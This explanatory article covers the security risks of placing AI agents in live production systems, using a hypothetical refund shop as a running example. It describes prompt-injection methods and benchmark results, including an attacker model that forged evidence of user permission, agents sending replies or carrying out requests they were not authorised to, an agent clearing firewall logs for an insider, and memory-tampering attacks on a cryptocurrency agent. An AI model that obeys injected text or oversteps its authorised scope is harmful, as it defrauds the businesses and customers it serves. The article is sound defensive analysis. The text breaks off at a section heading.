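# Security risks of embedding AI agents and models in live production systems

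## What does it mean to put an AI model inside a production system?

A production system is software in live use, whose actions affect real customers, data, money or equipment. Examples include a shop's checkout and the program that opens and closes valves at a waterworks. Organisations now place language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, inside these systems, where they answer customers, sort documents and, in some cases, issue payments or change server settings.

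An embedded model is one that the production system calls while it runs, so the model's output helps determine what happens to a particular customer. In development-time use, a programmer asks a model to write, test or review software, and the finished program can then run without calling a model. A mistake by an embedded model takes effect at once unless another part of the system stops it, whereas a mistake in development has to get past reviewers and tests before it reaches anyone.

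### Models, tools and agents

A language model takes in text and returns text, though many models also accept images and sound. Its input contains everything it works from: the deploying company's instructions, the customer's message, any documents the surrounding software has fetched, and the earlier part of the conversation. The software normally resends that conversation each time because the model keeps nothing between calls. The output usually involves some randomness, so the same input can produce different answers.

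To do more than produce text, a model needs tools, which are functions it can call to move money, send an email or change a database record, for example. The developer lists the tools in the model's input and describes each one and the values it requires. To call a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and the required values, such as "look up order" and an order number. Ordinary software then reads the call, runs the function with whatever access rights the developer has given it, and adds the result to the model's next input. A company can also use that software to refuse a call, cap an amount or wait for a person to approve.

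An agent is a model that chooses its next action in a loop and carries it out through tools. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, first issued in April 2025, lists three components: the model, the tools and the instructions. The loop typically runs until the model replies without calling a tool, an error occurs, or the run reaches a maximum number of turns. Under OpenAI's definition, a program that uses a model but does not let it control the order of the work is not an agent. This excludes simple chatbots and classifiers that label product reviews as positive or negative.

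Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the loop as a set of equations. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *O*ₜ, a partial view of its environment. It then updates its memory:

*M*ₜ = μ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *O*ₜ, *Z*ₜ₋₁, *E*ₜ₋₁)

Here *Z*ₜ₋₁ is the agent's previous reasoning and *E*ₜ₋₁ is the feedback from its last action. The model next generates a plan *Z*ₜ, whose probability depends on the memory and the observation. It then generates an action *A*ₜ, whose probability depends on the plan and the memory. The action changes the environment, and the cycle repeats.

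Anything that enters *O*ₜ can influence *A*ₜ, and because memory carries forward, an email the agent read at step one can still influence what it does at step nine. The equations have no term for whether an observation came from somebody entitled to give orders. Errors also matter more once a model has tools. As Arunkumar and colleagues point out, a hallucination (a fluent but false output) can then become a concrete failure rather than just incorrect text.

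### Attack surface, trust boundaries and least privilege

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can influence it. For an ordinary online shop, these include the login page, the order form and any outside software the shop has installed. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand warned that every component of an agent system widens this surface. A web search, for example, brings strangers' text into the model's input. So does monitoring an inbox, where a phishing email can lead the agent to download malware. Text that makes a model act against the intentions of the people it works for is called prompt injection.

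A trust boundary is the point where data from people the organisation does not control enters the parts of the system that act on it. Developers put checks there. For example, the quantity field on an order form accepts a whole number and rejects everything else. Free text is much harder to check because it has no fixed format to compare it with, and a model used to interpret the text must process whatever it says.

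Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of excess access: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Such access produces confused deputies, which are programs that someone tricks into using their legitimate powers on behalf of a person who lacks them. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has write access across the whole file system. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

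### One refund request, four designs

A hypothetical online shop takes refund requests by email. Under its policy, customers who write within 30 days of delivery can get a refund of up to the price they paid, sent to the card they used for the purchase. A staff member approves any refund over $200. The shop could give AI any of four roles in this process.

| Where the AI sits | Who can send the model text | What the model can change | Who checks the result |
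|---|---|---|---|
| (a) AI wrote the refund program and is absent when it runs | The developers, before release, along with any material they give it | Nothing in live use | Developers, who review and test the code before release |
| (b) A bounded model call extracts the order number and amount | Anyone who emails the shop | Two values, which go back to the program | The program, on every email, against the order record |
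| (c) An agent reads the email and calls the refund tool | Anyone who emails the shop, and anyone whose words appear in the orders it looks up | Refunds, up to whatever the tool accepts, and replies to customers | Nobody, unless the tool enforces limits or staff approve |
| (d) The agent also administers the customer database | Anyone who emails the shop or whose words sit in any customer record | Refunds, replies, and every customer's details and orders | Staff, afterwards, from the logs |

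Suppose a customer writes, "The jumper from order 48213, no, sorry, 48231, came with a torn sleeve. Could I have half of my eighty dollars back?"

The AI-written program in (a) searches the email for a number in the shop's order format and a sum of money. It finds two order numbers and no clear sum, so it passes the email to a member of staff. A request with one order number and a clear sum would have gone through without staff involvement. The program treats the email as characters to search, and if the program is sound, nothing in those characters can change the order of its operations. It may well have bugs, including some that the AI introduced, but developers can reproduce them and fix them in the code. Whole business procedures can take this form as compiled workflows, which a model writes once and people check before release.

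Design (b) can handle the muddled email. It uses a bounded model call, which happens at a fixed point in a program, returns a value in a fixed format and has no tools. Here the model returns the order number 48231 and the amount $40. The program then checks that the order exists, belongs to this customer and falls within the 30 days, and that the amount does not exceed the price. A hostile email might make the model return $80 instead, but an attacker gains very little from this, because the customer could have typed $80 into a web form and faced the same checks. This protection depends on the program treating both values as it would a stranger's entries in a form, rather than paying whatever amount the model returns.

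In (c) the policy moves out of the code and into written instructions for the agent. The agent can look up the order, read the courier's note, ask for a photograph or offer an exchange. This flexibility is the main appeal, and OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of work that suits agents because it involves judgement and exceptions. The drawback is that the 30-day rule is now just text in the model's input, alongside the customer's email. The shop can restore firm limits by writing them into the refund tool. OpenAI recommends rating every tool by its risk (whether it can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, how much money is involved) and using the rating to decide when to pause for checks. Without any such limit, a single email could cost the shop as much as its account will pay out.

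Design (d) usually starts as a convenience. The agent already reads customer records, so the shop also lets it correct addresses and merge duplicate accounts. The agent can then rewrite every order, although its job only requires reading one. An email can now harm customers who never wrote to the shop. It can also defeat the remaining checks, since a refund tool that compares the amount with the order record gives little protection against an agent that can edit the record.

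The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar scenario, in which an agent that sorts support tickets has broad access from start-up. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component and from there reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack may not be obvious in the logs at first. In a similar scenario about procurement, the agencies note that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity look legitimate in the audit record.

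Most of the live agents for which there is good evidence fall between (b) and (c). *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance, and the model worked within each step. Among the surveyed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. One team let its agent read production data and write bug reports for engineers, but gave it no power to change anything. However, 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data, and the interviewed teams prioritized correctness over security. The researchers recruited respondents largely from their own networks between April and November 2025, so the study is better evidence of how teams build agents than of how many agents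 exist. Companies that sell AI, including Amazon, Google and IBM, helped fund the work.

### How many organisations run agents

About half of large American companies had deployed AI agents by spring 2026. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) puts the share at 53%, compared with 55% a quarter earlier. The firm surveyed 204 US business leaders in April and May, all at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion.

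Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report a lower figure from a larger and more international McKinsey survey, which drew 1,719 respondents in 97 countries in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year before. At smaller organisations the share was 22%. "Scaling" is looser than running in production, and the functions include software engineering, so an agent that only helps write code before release can count. Both KPMG and McKinsey sell advice on adopting AI.

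Official statistics cover firms of every size and look quite different. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a US Census Bureau survey and reports that 18% of firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded (a response rate of around 10%). In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI and 18% used language models. Neither survey counts agents, but a firm that runs an agent is using AI, so these figures give a rough upper limit on the share of firms running agents. The ONS attributes part of the gap between surveys to who answers and what they are asked, since executives take a broad view of whether their firm uses AI anywhere and larger firms adopt more of it.

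### The dispute

People who build these systems and people who defend them disagree about how much a live model should be allowed to do, and often about whether it should be there at all. The six agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance want organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and to consider other solutions, including dropping low-value processes, though they observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. OpenAI, which sells the models, recommends agents for work that requires judgement, such as refund approval, but concedes that a program with fixed rules may be enough for tasks that don't. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 83% of practitioners who had evaluated ordinary software or human labour for the same job preferred the agent, though all of them had already deployed or piloted one.

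Companies may be losing confidence in unsupervised agents. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that allowed some production changes with only automated checks, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. A drop that large in one month may be partly due to differences in who answered. The disagreement is about how much of an agent's usefulness a company keeps if AI only writes the software, and how tightly a design can contain the damage if the model stays in production.

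## Why can outside text take control of a model, and can that be fixed?

Suppose the shop picks design (c), where the refund policy exists only as written instructions to the agent. A customer who bought an $80 jumper four months ago asks for $900 and includes a paragraph worded like a notice from the shop's management that the usual limits do not apply to this order. The agent's input contains two sets of rules, one from the shop and one from the customer. If the customer's rules have more influence on the model's output, the model will call the refund tool for $900, and the software behind the tool will pay unless the tool has limits of its own.

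This is a direct prompt injection, because the attacker is the person the model is dealing with. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves the text somewhere the model will read it while working for someone else. Say a customer asks about a late parcel. The agent looks up the order and finds the courier's delivery note, where the driver has added an instruction for whoever handles the query to ask the customer for card details. If the agent follows it, the customer receives that request from the shop's real address, and neither the customer nor the shop's staff need ever see the note.

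An email can carry a direct or an indirect injection. The refund customer's injection is direct because the agent under attack is answering that customer. If an assistant sorts its owner's inbox, anyone who emails the owner can attempt an indirect injection.

Prompt injection also differs from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to drop its developer's safety rules, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. The victim of an injection is usually the organisation that runs the model or the person using it. Some attacks combine the two.

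Prompt injection has been compared to older attacks on databases since it was first reported. In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection". That same month a Twitter user asked whether anyone could do the equivalent of SQL injection to services built on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and called this a prompt injection attack. The programmer Simon Willison independently came up with the same name in September and popularized it. In those first cases, the attacker entered the malicious text directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described indirect attacks and demonstrated them against several models, including GPT-4. By then models had begun to search the web and open documents, so an attacker could put instructions in that material without ever contacting the model.

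### How databases solved a similar problem

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose the shop's website has a page where staff look up orders by surname, and a careless programmer builds each command by pasting the surname into a line of SQL:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Khan'`

The database uses the quotation marks to tell where the surname starts and ends, and returns Khan's orders. Then someone looks up a customer called O'Brien:

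`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the surname. It then tries to read "Brien" as the next part of the command, fails, and reports an error. Part of a customer's name has accidentally become part of the program. An attacker does this on purpose by putting valid SQL after the apostrophe, which the database runs with the website's access rights. A single search box can therefore let an attacker read or alter everything in the database.

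The remedy is a parameterised query, which works in a fixed order:

1. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the surname will go: `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`
2. The database parses the command, meaning that it works out the grammar, and settles on a plan: go through the orders and compare each surname with a value still to come.
3. The program sends the surname separately, and the database compares it with the stored names as a plain string of characters.

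Parsing finishes before the surname arrives, so nothing a person types in that field can become a command. The protection doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so it also covers new ones. Processors have comparable defences that mark regions of memory as data and prevent anything stored there from running.

### Why a model has no equivalent

A parameterised query has two inputs, and the database handles them differently. If *c* is the command and *v* the value, the result is

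run(parse(*c*), *v*)

and *v* never passes through the parser. A language model has one input. Software cuts all the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them in a single sequence. If the shop's instructions take up tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₖ and the customer's email takes up *t*ₖ₊₁ to *t*ₙ, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token:

*P*(*t*ₙ₊₁ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ, *t*ₖ₊₁, …, *t*ₙ)

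The software picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. It produces tool calls the same way it produces ordinary prose. Every earlier token can affect the result, and the formula does not treat position *k* as a boundary.

Developers put special markers between their own instructions, the user's messages and tool results, and training makes models give some of these sections more weight than others. But the markers are tokens like the rest of the text, and the model learned how to treat them from examples. It may treat them correctly 999 times in 1,000, but no mechanism ensures that it will the remaining time.

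Training a model to ignore every instruction in an email would not help much, because some of those instructions are requests the agent was installed to act on. A customer who emails a shop to ask "Could I have half of my eighty dollars back?" is making one. Unlike a database, which never has any reason to execute a surname, an agent has to let a stranger's words influence what it does. The difficulty is limiting that influence to what the stranger is entitled to ask for.

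David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), set out the official British version of this argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Experienced web security specialists, he had noticed, tended to assume that prompt injection and SQL injection were alike. He considers that assumption dangerous because it encourages people to wait for, or buy, a complete fix. SQL injection has one because the database itself distinguishes data from instructions. In a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the same way.

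David C prefers to compare a model to a confused deputy. Developers can normally fix such a program by making it check whose authority it is acting on. For example, ordinary software could have checked whether the person asking was in the privileged IT group, and the patching agent in the previous section could then have refused to clear the firewall logs. But a model infers who wants what, and with what authority, from its input text, and an attacker can write some of that text. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

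For the shop, this means treating the refund tool as something every customer can operate. David C says an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. He wants ordinary software to restrict what those tools will do, and if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests the job may not suit a language model. He also worries about timing, because organisations are now adding models to most of their applications. SQL injection appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites that had no defences. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

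His argument shows that models lack a guarantee, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they will fail. A human clerk has no separate channel for instructions either, and reads forged and real memos in the same way, yet companies let clerks approve refunds. If models became good enough at telling forged instructions from real ones, the lack of a guarantee might matter as little in practice as it does with clerks. There is now a fair amount of evidence on how well models can do this.

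### Filters, marked data and training

Filters examine incoming text before it reaches the model. The simplest ones block known phrases, and David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can always reword the attack. Better filters are small models that score text for signs of injection. They catch a wider range of wordings, but their scores can be wrong.

A second approach marks outside content as data, for instance by enclosing it in labelled tags. According to David C, Microsoft found that this makes injection harder. Marking works to the extent that the model has learned to treat marked text differently, so it can aid the model's judgement but can't replace a parser.

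Developers can also train the model to resist injections. In one common method, they pair each input that contains an injection with two answers, one that sticks to the user's request and one that follows the injected text. They then train the model to make the first answer more probable. This needs no extra software at run time, and it can reduce the success rate of the attacks researchers use to test it to very low levels.

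Defences often look most effective when attackers don't take them into account. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who adapted to a particular defence could get past most of the published defences they tried.

### A test with 4,200 pairs of emails

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) questions whether separating instructions from data is the right goal. An email might request a travel refund and mention that the head of department has approved it. The statement about approval is a claim, not an instruction, and what matters is whether it is true. An agent that disregards all such claims will reject genuine approvals along with invented ones.

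To test existing defences on this kind of content, they generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in only one clause. In one version, the clause asserted authority, for example by citing a company policy or an earlier agreement that let the recipient's assistant reply. The neutral version instead made an ordinary request, sometimes adding that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version used the phrases that injection filters learn to look for. An email assistant that could send messages then read each email under one of two requests from its user. The restrictive request asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. The permissive request authorised a reply.

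Two filters from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could barely distinguish the authority emails from the neutral ones. Their AUROC scores were 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen authority email a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect filter scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5, so Prompt Guard did slightly worse than chance. The test was hard and perhaps unfair, because the filters received only the email, and whether a claim of permission is false depends on what the user said. The result is better evidence that nobody can detect false claims of permission from the email alone than that the filters fail at the job Meta built them for.

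Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available Meta model, with SecAlign-70B, a version of it that researchers had trained further to resist injection.

| Share of cases in which the assistant sent a reply | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Reply not authorised, neutral email | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Reply not authorised, email asserting authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
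| Reply authorised, neutral email | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Reply authorised, email asserting authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign, which was trained to resist prompt injection, sent unauthorised replies far more often than the model without that training. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training either taught SecAlign to suppress responses to particular wording patterns or assumed a simpler situation in which acting on outside text is never appropriate. Here, the assistant's instructions allowed it to act when appropriate.

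The claims of authority made little difference, however, raising the rate of unauthorised replies by 4.2 percentage points in Llama and 3.1 points in SecAlign. Both models mostly failed by answering emails when the user had asked only to hear about them. The instructions also told the assistant to send messages without asking the user first, which removed a step a cautious person would take. The experiment therefore shows that injection training can leave a model worse at respecting the limits of a request, but it is weaker evidence that such training makes models easier to deceive.

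SecAlign was also worse than Llama at reporting attacks. The researchers gave both models about 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier public contest, and asked for summaries that flagged anything suspicious. Neither model sent an unauthorised message. Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%, so a company using SecAlign would have learned of far fewer attempted attacks.

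Newer models do much better on the fixed emails. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly sent a reply in 0.67% of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second copy of the same model write the attacks. They gave it the assistant's instructions, feedback after each failure, and up to 15 tries in each of three separate runs per scenario. It succeeded in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios, most often by fabricating evidence that the user had already given permission. Its first email worked 61.4% of the time. The best emails, reused unchanged on other companies' models, worked 63.3% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 89.3% on the older GPT-5.2 and 92.6% on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

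Arguments without forged evidence were less effective. The researchers told the attacker to rely on persuasion alone, for example by arguing that not replying might cause harm. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded in 79% of cases against GPT-5.2, but the attacker kept breaking its instructions and hinting that the user had consented. The researchers treat that figure as exploratory.

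Some failures occurred without an attacker. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email contained two requests, one that the agent had permission to carry out and another that would send information outside the organisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the unauthorised request 6% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user had stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also carried out fewer out-of-scope requests after a few routine requests had shown what a task normally involved. Its rate fell from 29.9% to 7.0%, with smaller drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Companies can provide both explicit limits and this kind of context, and writing the limits down takes little effort.

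### Is the problem impossible to solve?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain these results with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy published by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum in 2004. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Each norm has five parts: the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition that permits the flow, such as consent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory to actions. They argue that many injections give false information about one of the five parts, which would make the action appropriate if it were true. For example, the fake management notice in the refund email gives a false sender, and an invented approval gives a false permission.

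From this they argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. An appendix makes part of the argument precise. Take a customer who writes that a manager has agreed to a $900 refund. Let *w*⁺ be the situation in which the manager really did agree, and *w*⁻ the one in which the customer made it up. Let *O* be everything the agent can observe when it has to decide, including its memory and the results of any checks. If no check can separate the two situations, then

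*O*(*w*⁺) = *O*(*w*⁻)

and the agent, whatever its policy, pays with the same probability *p* in both. Its chance of paying the fraudster is *p*, and its chance of refusing the honest customer is 1 − *p*. The two error rates always add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. An agent that always makes the same decision gets one of the situations wrong every time.

The proof is sound, but it depends heavily on the first equation, which requires the observations to be the same in both situations. Suppose the refund software looks for the approval in a register that only managers can edit. The register has an entry in one situation and none in the other, so the observations differ and the theorem no longer applies to that pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge in their appendix that a trusted verifier removes the ambiguity, and that the theorem does not prove indistinguishable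 pairs exist in every deployment. They rely instead on the informal claim that attackers can invent endlessly many contexts, while each method of checking covers only some of them.

How easily a false story can manipulate an agent depends on the agent's job. A fraudster can tell a shop's agent any number of stories, but all of them have to end in a refund, so the shop can require the same records before every payment, whatever the story. An assistant that handles an executive's correspondence is much harder to protect. An email may warn that an important client will leave unless somebody confirms a meeting today, and the assistant has no record it can check to see whether that is true. It could ask the executive, which usually settles the matter, but an assistant that asks about everything saves little time.

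Verification also has to come through a channel the attacker cannot write to. In design (d), where the agent can edit the customer database, an injection could make the agent add an approval to the record and then check that same record for approval.

The theorem would apply equally to a human clerk with the same information, and businesses have long dealt with this by comparing the costs of the two errors. Suppose one claimed approval in 50 is false, a fraudulent refund costs the shop $900, and passing a genuine claim to a manager costs $10 of staff time. Paying every claim would lose an average of $18 per claim, while passing them all to a manager would cost about $10, so the shop should pass them on even though nearly every customer is honest. If the refund were $50, paying every claim would lose only $1 per claim, and the shop would do better to accept some fraud.

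This also shows a limit of the comparison with databases. A parameterised query stops a surname from being run as a command, but it doesn't stop a customer from giving a false surname. Even if someone invented a model that kept instructions and data perfectly separate, people could still lie to it. The shop had dishonest customers before it had an agent, but under design (c) a model now decides what counts as proof.

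### How well current models resist

The sceptics' case was strongest in 2025. That August, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Models have since become much better at resisting them, and the best public record of this improvement is in the system cards that developers release with new models to describe their tests.

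Anthropic's cards allow a comparison over time. The figures below come from those cards and from tests by the security company Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and its later article on Claude Opus 5, and in VentureBeat's articles on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. "Safeguards" are protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

| Model | What the test covered | Attack success rate |
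|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks | 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten, 63% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Writing code | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Writing code, against an attacker that adapts | 7.03% of single attempts, 2.09% with safeguards |
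| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan general benchmark | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan general benchmark | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Working in a web browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |

The general benchmark gives the cleanest comparison, and the rate there fell by more than half between May and July. Other rows are harder to compare. Opus 4.8 did worse at coding than Opus 4.6, but it may have faced a stronger attacker. The two results for Opus 4.6 show that the setting also matters a great deal, so a buyer would learn very little from the coding figure alone about an agent that operates websites.

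Boris Cherny, who works on Anthropic's coding agent, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a comment that Willison (2026) republished. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the model was the most robust the company had tested until then on an outside benchmark of indirect injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. But resistance does not improve evenly, since the same card reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

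OpenAI's and Google's models did much worse in the Gray Swan test of late 2025. The Decoder reported attack success rates as high as 92% against models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Those models are about a year old, so the figures are not a reliable guide to what the two companies sell today. OpenAI has been less optimistic than Cherny about the long run. According to The Decoder, it conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

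Developers benefit from good results on these tests, but they do not run all of them alone. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) drew on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection. Their team included staff from Gray Swan, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies.

A more serious concern is that many benchmarks give the attacker a goal unrelated to the user's task, as *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out. In the paper's example, a user asks for a workshop announcement based on some planning notes. An attacker could add text to the notes to make the model print "HACKED" instead of the announcement. A subtler attacker would try to get a normal announcement with the starting time moved from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. A model could resist the first attack simply because the result looks nothing like an announcement,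 and still fall for the second.

Gong and colleagues built a benchmark of these subtler goals and tested seven models on it, with three attempts per task. They fixed the attacks in advance and did not tune them to any model. On language tasks such as answering questions, attacks that aimed for a plausible but wrong answer had success rates 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher than the standard attacks, depending on the model. For attacks that aimed for a harmful addition, such as a private phone number in the announcement, the increase was 1.7 to 17.3 points. The success rate against SecAlign-70B, the model specially trained to resist injection, rose from 3.2% for standard attacks to 36.7% for wrong answers and 18.4% for harmful additions.

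These attacks relied on help that a real attacker might lack, including a correct answer for each task. In the refund shop, lacking that answer would not be much of an obstacle, because a fraudster knows what a normal refund looks like. The fraudster would also much rather raise a $40 refund to $80 than make the agent print "HACKED".

### Why a low rate may not be enough

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

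1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That chance reaches 50% at the 69th attempt and 99% at the 459th. An attacker can make this many attempts by email, since emails cost almost nothing to send and software can write them.

Real attempts are not independent, as the results for Opus 4.5 show. Its attack success rate was 4.7% at one attempt, from which the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success in half the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average is still 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts at each scenario would succeed in only 43% of them, because repeated attempts don't help in the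 half where attacks never work.

Assuming independence can also understate the risk. The formula treats the hundredth email as no better than the first, but a competent attacker learns from each failure. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a success rate of 0.67% with fixed emails and 96.7% with an attacker that could revise its work over at most 45 tries per scenario. Tests with fixed attacks are therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker would achieve.

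The true success rate can be above zero even when a test records no successes. If the rate in browser scenarios like Anthropic's were 2.3%, a run of 129 without a success would still happen about one time in 20. The result for Opus 5 is good evidence that the rate is below a few per cent for attacks of the kind tested, but it cannot show that the rate is one in a million, a figure a bank might want before letting strangers write to an agent that moves money.

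Attackers can also spread their attempts across many targets. Someone who sent 15 emails to each of 1,000 shops, all running an agent with the 2.0% rate that Opus 5 had on the general benchmark, could expect to succeed at about 20 of them. Repeated attempts give defenders a chance to notice, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack. Logging works better for a shop that receives all 100 emails than for one of 1,000 shops that receive a few each.

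How much this matters depends on what an attacker gains by succeeding. If the refund tool can't pay more than $200 without staff approval, a 2% chance of success is worth at most $4 on average to the attacker for each shop, and the shop can probably accept that risk. A 2% chance is much more serious if the agent can also export the customer database.

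## What do tools, credentials, memory and outside connectors add to the risk?

The harm a misled model can do depends on what the company has connected it to. Security engineers sort that harm into three kinds. In a breach of confidentiality, someone reads data they have no right to see. In a breach of integrity, someone changes data or moves money without authority. In a loss of availability, people can't use a system they need. Everything the company connects to the model creates a risk of at least one of these.

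### Three kinds of tool misuse

The same tool call can be proper or a breach, depending on who wanted it and why. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, use the example of deleting a file, which is routine cleaning up if the user asked for it and sabotage if the order came from text planted in a document. They define the context of an action at step *t* as

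*C*ₜ = (*p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *S*ₜ, *G*)

where *p* is the user's request, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ the actions and results so far, *M*ₜ the agent's memory, *E*ₜ the state of outside systems, *S*ₜ the set of people and systems that have proved their identity, and *G* the record of who may access what. An action is secure only if the agent is pursuing a goal the user authorised, the action serves that goal, the instruction came from an authenticated source, and data moves only where permissions allow. Ordinary access control covers *S*ₜ and *G*. It can establish that the refund agent may pay $80, but not whether anyone with authority wanted it to.

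Tool use goes wrong in three ways, and each breaks different conditions. An attacker can steer the agent, as when the courier's note made it ask a customer for card details. An authorised user can ask for too much, like the insider who got the patching agent to clear the firewall logs. The agent can also make a mistake on its own. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents fail, describes an agent that misreads an instruction and deletes active files because they match the word "old".

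A filter for injected text helps only against the attacker. Checking the requester's own rights would stop the insider but not the file deletion, since that user was entitled to delete files. Limiting what the tool can do reduces the damage in all three cases. The three cases can be hard to tell apart afterwards because the log may record the same tool call each time. Siu and colleagues assume an idealised function that identifies which input led to an action, but acknowledge that developers would have to infer this from a neural network's workings.

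### Tools that write or pay

A misled model with read-only tools can leak data or give a wrong answer. If its tools can also change records or make payments, integrity is at risk too. The severity of the harm depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. A shop can restore a customer's address from a backup, but nobody can normally reverse a cryptocurrency transfer.

Princeton University's AI blog describes research on Eliza, an agent that handles cryptocurrency. Eliza chooses its actions based on users' messages, its saved chat history and its long-term memory, so an attacker who can alter any of these may be able to redirect the money. According to the blog, agents are fairly well defended against a user who orders them to send funds. Altering the saved history is a subtler attack, because the agent treats it as a record of what has already happened.

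Tools that can do lasting damage are becoming more common. Chatbots reach outside services such as Gmail through connectors, which are packages of tools usually supplied by the service's owner. *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, by PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of AI suppliers, counted the actions that connectors offered to ChatGPT. The total rose from 7,148 in May 2026 to 20,214 at the end of June. The number that OpenAI flags as able to delete or overwrite data rose from 798 to 2,415. Their share of all actions rose only from 11% to 12%, so most of the increase came from growth in the total number of actions.

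### Credentials broader than the task

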